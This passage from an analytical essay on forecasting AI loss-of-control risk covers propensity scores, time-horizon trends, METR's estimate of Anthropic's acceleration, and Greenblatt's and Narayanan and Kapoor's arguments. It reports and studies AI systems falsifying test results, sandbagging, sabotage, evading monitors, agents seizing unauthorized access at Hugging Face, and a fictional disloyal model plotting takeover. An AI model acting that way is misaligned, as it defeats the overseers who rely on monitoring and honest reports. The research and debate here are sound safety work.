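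Some of the tasks are also doubtful measures of their factor. On one of the two curiosity tasks, a model scores higher the more often it asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request. But a careful assistant should often ask for clarification, and asking a person is one of the ways to stop safely in Bouke's model of agents that exceed their limits. All the motive tasks consist of questions or dialogue, so none shows what a model does when it has tools and an opportunity.

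### How well the score predicts

Huang and colleagues tested the score on 13 models, whose scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. They also ran each model through 400 simulated cases, 20 for each of 20 scenarios. The scenarios included killing a rival program to free up memory, falsifying test results in favour of an AI system, and tricking another agent into giving access to a database. A case counted as a failure only if the model took the dangerous action and a monitor based on GPT-4.1 missed it.

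A model's score correlated strongly with its average failure rate, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Across individual pairings of a model with a scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The score was therefore better at ranking models than at predicting which model would fail in which scenario. Because the sample was only thirteen models, a measured correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true one from about 0.54 to 0.95. The real uncertainty is probably wider, because five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

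The score also reflected something besides general ability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure, which Huang and colleagues attribute to differences in evasion. The models were generally good at recognising when they were being monitored, with an average of 0.71 for situational awareness. They scored far lower for acting on that knowledge, at 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage.

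But the simulations often steered the model towards the dangerous act. In one, the instructions told the model to analyse a piece of malicious software, save the harmful part in a hidden folder, and then destroy the software. A model that saved the harmful part was partly just following instructions, so the failure rate reflects obedience as well as motive. Huang and colleagues also built every scenario around one aspect from each factor, so some correlation with the score was likely from the start. GPT-4.1 is much older than most of the models it monitored, so evading it is weak evidence that a model could evade a developer's current defences.

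The correlation doesn't show that multiplication is the right formula either, since a sum of the same three factors might have predicted failures about as well. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the product leaves out finer interactions between the factors, and that they validated it on simulations, not on real losses of control.

The best evidence that the score is useful comes from an attempt to fix a model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B only on the three motives for which it had scored above 0.3. Its average failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Training on all five motives lowered the rate by the same amount but did more harm to the model's general abilities. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion this model was best at lowered the rate further, to 22%. The component scores helped the researchers choose what to work on, and they can do this even if multiplying them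 doesn't give a meaningful probability.

### The case for using numbers

Carlsmith gives numbers because phrases like "significant risk" make it hard to know what someone believes or where two people disagree. That is also a reason to give numbers here, even though many of the inputs are invented or uncertain. If one analyst puts a scenario at 1% and another at 20%, they can compare their estimates for each step and may find that they differ on only one. They can then look for a test that bears on that step.

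People can also notice when a numerical prediction is wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If damage hardly changes from year to year, the model's makers have to revise it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

Comparisons can be useful even when the absolute risk estimates are inaccurate. In the three-node example, raising the chance that the security team is alert from 50% to 80% lowers the risk from 29% to 13%. Halving the model's chance of breaking in when the team isn't alert lowers it to 15%. A company could conclude that the two measures are about equally effective and choose the cheaper one, provided its errors affect both calculations similarly.

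Other industries go further and set numerical limits. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation engineers have records of an enormous number of flights and can test parts until they break. A similar limit for power-seeking would be attractive, but no AI developer could currently show that takeover attempts occur less than once in a billion hours of use. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events that nobody would accept. They recommend the same for AI, but concede that developers understand their models too poorly to give firm guarantees.

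For scenarios with hardly any data, broad bands may be a sensible compromise. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to place each risk in a band that spans an order of magnitude or more, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Bands can't show small improvements, but the earlier examples suggest that such small differences would seldom be reliable anyway. A band can also be enough for a decision. If a company's limit is one in 10,000, every value in the example band is too high, so the company can decide to hold back the model without a more exact estimate.

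## Projecting from today's results to future models

A risk estimate describes the models tested, and a developer may be using a better one within months. Anyone who relies on the estimate therefore needs some idea of when models will be able to carry out a step that they can't carry out now. Forecasters usually estimate this by extending a trend.

### Dating a step

Suppose a scenario step, such as building the software to run hundreds of stolen servers, would take a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The number of doublings in between is

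log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8.

METR's figures from January 2026 include several doubling times, depending on how far back the trend starts.

| Trend | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 338 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 498 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 745 days | February 2028 |

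The starting year alone moves the date by 13 months, before any doubt about the data.

The calculation also assumes that the step resembles METR's tasks, which are mostly software problems with a checkable answer. That assumption holds for writing server software but not for keeping the servers hidden. The calculation further assumes that the model's horizon is what limits it. If the model can already write the software but has no way to pay for servers, a longer horizon won't enable it to complete the step.

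A 50% success rate may also be too low. If the success curve has the shape used earlier, with k equal to 1, a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. The horizon must then double two more times to raise the chance of completing the month-long job from 50% to 80%, which moves the earliest date from January 2027 to July 2027. Raising the chance from 50% to 99% takes 6.6 doublings, which moves the date to August 2028.

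The assumption of a steady rate looks doubtful too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Progress could have shifted once to a faster, steady rate, or the rate could still be rising, and the two possibilities give very different dates for capabilities projected to arrive a few years out.

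Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 that people took METR's trend as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. The objection still holds, because a projected date for AI to complete month-long software tasks doesn't establish when it will do anything else.

### The cyber trend

AISI has used a similar method to estimate a doubling time for cyber tasks. In late 2025 it estimated about eight months, and in early 2026 it revised this to a little under five. The horizon would grow less than threefold in a year at the first rate and more than fivefold at the second.

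Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed above both trends. Two models are too few to show whether the trend had become steeper or had jumped once. AISI's later results on its Zero Energy range don't resolve this, because a range measures the success rate on one long attack, not task length. But anyone who had used the eight-month figure to plan safeguards for 2026 would have had them ready too late.

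### AI 2027

The best-known attempt to build a whole scenario on such trends is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, increasingly do the research that produces their successors. *AI 2027* starts from METR's finding that time horizons had doubled every seven months until 2024 and about every four months since, and assumes that the doublings will keep getting faster.

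That assumption does a great deal of work. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, the total time for any number of doublings, however large, is less than

4 / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 27 months.

Models would then reach a century-long horizon soon after a month-long one. No real trend can follow such a curve to the end, and it is hard to tell from past data where the trend would leave the curve.

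In the story, particular capabilities make particular events possible.

| Date in the story | Capability | What follows | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 could break into servers, copy itself there and avoid detection | The company keeps it internal; China steals its weights a month later | Replication tests and cyber ranges, without a security team searching |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers | The company runs 200,000 copies, and its algorithms improve four times as fast | Time horizons and coding benchmarks |
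| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms the best human AI researchers | It plans to make its successor loyal to itself | Very little |
| October 2027 | No new capability; someone leaks the evidence against Agent-4 | A committee decides whether to slow down | None |

*AI 2027* notes that Agent-2's ability to survive outside the company doesn't show that it would want to. The scenario depends on Agent-4's disloyalty, which is a propensity, and capability trends don't help predict it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did work against their instructions, but for a test score, and nothing measured so far shows a model with an aim that lasts from one generation to the next. Capability tests couldn't measure the decisions of governments and company boards at all.

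A February 2026 self-assessment of *AI 2027* found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the AI programmer forecast for March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that reality may since have moved a few months ahead of the scenario on one important point, because the speed-up in AI research it placed in early 2027 seems to have happened already. But the grades so far cover the scenario's early and measurable parts, so they are weak evidence about its ending, in which AI kills almost everyone by 2030.

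### METR's estimate for Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling times shrink. METR's 11-week study inside Anthropic is the most detailed outside attempt to check whether this is happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

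METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Overall pace, compared with the earlier period | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
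| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, progress from other sources must have sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose that half of past progress came from compute and half from better methods. For the overall rate of progress to double while the contribution from compute stayed the same, the contribution from methods would have to triple. The equal split is hypothetical, but the contribution from methods would have to more than double under any split in which compute played a part.

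Staff reported much larger effects on their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated it at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff could have answered honestly even if AI only doubled the overall pace of their work. If half of a researcher's work goes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the work overall goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

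Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster. That is a real danger, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. That judgement has some value because METR is independent and willing to disagree with Anthropic, but it is worth less than evidence that critics could reanalyse.

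### Lower estimates and objections

Earlier estimates were mostly lower, though they often measured different things. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer for the change in speed was 3 times, which METR expected to overstate the change in value.

In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined Anthropic's suggestion of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken strictly, this would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

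Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic models, that increase implies that each researcher's output more than doubled. The estimate holds only if new code is as good and as concise as old code, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

Anthropic's published figures also rose. Zvi cites an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes unreleased models. Zvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong.

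Rodriguez thinks the strongest objection to the index figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord gets 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, replies that the index is only the part of METR's case that Anthropic didn't redact. This may be true, but readers would have to give weight to evidence they can't see. Rodriguez also replies that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result on public data, expecting to undermine it, and came away convinced.

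METR gives reasons why progress could be slower or faster than its results suggest. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on real work, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Including other developers' models also lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had been catching up or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. But automating more of the research could speed progress further. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data likely to prevent progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident.

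The public evidence seems to best support a speed-up of about 1.4 to 2 times. If horizons rise in step with the index, applying this speed-up to the fastest trend above would shorten the time to a month-long horizon from 338 days to between 169 and 241 days.

### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion about automated research inadequately supported. Among other weaknesses, the argument did not account for the possibility of research accelerating substantially before AI could automate all of it.

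In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

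METR thought the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold of two years of progress in one year, even though it rated their risk as low. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to trigger precautions before the danger arrives. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating the implications.

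The episode shows that a threshold is of little use when a measurement's uncertainty is wider than its distance from the threshold. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, no one could tell in which month the company passed 2. Anthropic could have set an earlier trigger, at the point where it could no longer rule out a doubling.

Faster progress also uses up safety margins sooner. If a developer's inability argument includes a margin meant to last six months, that margin will last only three if the rate of progress doubles. The developer would then have to test twice as often to keep the same protection, and the tests take longer to build as the models improve.

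### Skills that lag and gains that jump

An analyst using a fault tree needs dates for many steps. An AND junction is met on the latest of its branches' dates, and an OR junction on the earliest. Suppose a step requires both month-long software work and 40 hours of judgement about opponents. The software skill might arrive in 338 days. If the horizon for judgement is now one hour and doubles every 196 days, it would take 1,043 days to reach 40 hours. The judgement figures are made up, because nobody has a trend for judgement about opponents. Without one, the software date is only a lower limit on the date of the whole step, and the analyst has no good way to estimate how much later the true date is.

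The main reason to be cautious about applying METR's doubling trend to a whole scenario is that Kinniment and colleagues chose their November evaluations for their relevance to AI research. A skill such as hiding from a search could go a year without improving, and the results would not change.

Progress can also come in jumps. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used Claude Mythos Preview's rise on a capability index to estimate that the time horizon had doubled 2.86 times in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. That would have raised the horizon from 12 hours to 87. At METR's fastest rate, it would then have reached a working month by about the end of June 2026, six months ahead of the trend. The estimate was probably too high, since even the working-week horizon reported for later models such as GPT-6 Astra is well below 87 hours. But a smaller jump could also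 surprise a developer that schedules its tests by date rather than by training compute.

### Why risk can rise faster than ability

So far this treats capability as the only thing that changes. In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Greenblatt gives three reasons why risk should rise with it:

- Misalignment becomes more likely. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down has more room to deceive its developer undetected, and more of its ability may come from long training by trial and error, which he thinks makes misalignment likelier.
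- People use the model more and give it more access. Current models have few chances to cause serious harm because nobody yet trusts them with high-stakes work.
- The model is better at gaining power, whether by slowly sabotaging security in its assigned job, escaping control, or taking over after it has escaped.

The risk from a future model depends on how likely it is to be misaligned (propensity), how many opportunities it has to seek power (affordances) and how often it succeeds (capability). These factors multiply. If all three doubled, the risk would be eight times as high, but a capability trend would show only the doubling in how often the model succeeds.

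Greenblatt gives rough figures for a company that makes no particular effort against hidden misalignment, expressing each as the chance of an AI takeover that would be equally bad.

| What the AI systems can do | Equivalent chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Speed up AI research and development 3 times | 0.25% |
| Speed it up 10 times | 5% |
| Just fully automate it | 25% |

He calls these guesses very uncertain and sensitive to how the systems work. Between the first row and the second, the speed-up rises by a factor of about three and the risk by a factor of 20. His measure is the speed-up of research, whereas METR's factor of two is the pace of capability gains, so METR's figure can't be used directly to place Anthropic just below the first row. By the earlier calculation with an equal split, doubling the pace of capability gains could correspond to tripling the speed of research.

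He also expects misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high, because the models will lack the access and skill to act on it effectively. He thinks this is less likely if models keep writing their reasoning legibly, since misalignment might then become plausible only when they are already very capable. In that case, an early sign of misalignment would give less warning, but he thinks the total risk would be substantially lower.

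### Defences improve too

The tasks behind a trend stay fixed so that results are comparable, but the targets in a scenario don't. Suppose that a model's horizon doubles every four months, while better defences double the skilled work that an intrusion takes every six. The model then gains on its target with a doubling time of

1 / (1/4 − 1/6) = 12 months,

three times as long as the capability trend alone would suggest. If the defences kept pace exactly, the step would never get any closer.

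Nobody has measured such a rate for defenders, though models clearly help them. Rodriguez reports that Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across the major operating systems and browsers, and each one that the makers fix is one fewer for an escaped model to use. But a fix only protects the networks that install it, and an escaped model that just needs a computer somewhere can target networks that haven't. Defence by AI also depends on the defending model being loyal. If a company uses copies of one model to do research and other copies to monitor them, its defences might be weakest in the scenario it worries about, where the model is disloyal.

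### The objection that capability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object to using AI capabilities to predict when AI will become dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans became powerful through tools and institutions rather than better brains, and that an AI system will have as much power as people let it have. Organisations are slow to adopt new technology where mistakes could do serious harm, and expect a system to prove itself in minor work first. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society can use familiar measures, such as audits, monitoring and minimal permissions, to stop capability from turning into power. They also doubt that AI will greatly outdo trained people at persuading others to act against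 their own interests.

This is right as a criticism of trend lines, since three or four more doublings won't give a customer service model the authority to move money. But Greenblatt's second reason is a serious reply, because people grant a system access when it is useful, and more capable systems are more useful. Adoption has been fast inside AI companies, though it may be slow in hospitals. If METR is right, Anthropic's use of its own models is now the main cause of its acceleration.

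AI agents can also gain access without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was an ordinary security failure, which ordinary security measures can fix, and that the agents lost their access within days. The evidence on persuasion is also mixed for their argument. AI has since beaten professional canvassers at raising donations, but persuading people to give away part of a £1 bonus is very different from persuading them to act against their own interests.

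Their objection is strongest for scenarios that begin in banks, power grids or armies, where someone has to decide to connect the AI system, and weakest for a rogue deployment inside an AI company, where agents already write the code and run the experiments. For the first kind of scenario, an analyst should estimate both when people will grant access and when a model could exploit it, and use the later date, unless the model could get access for itself.
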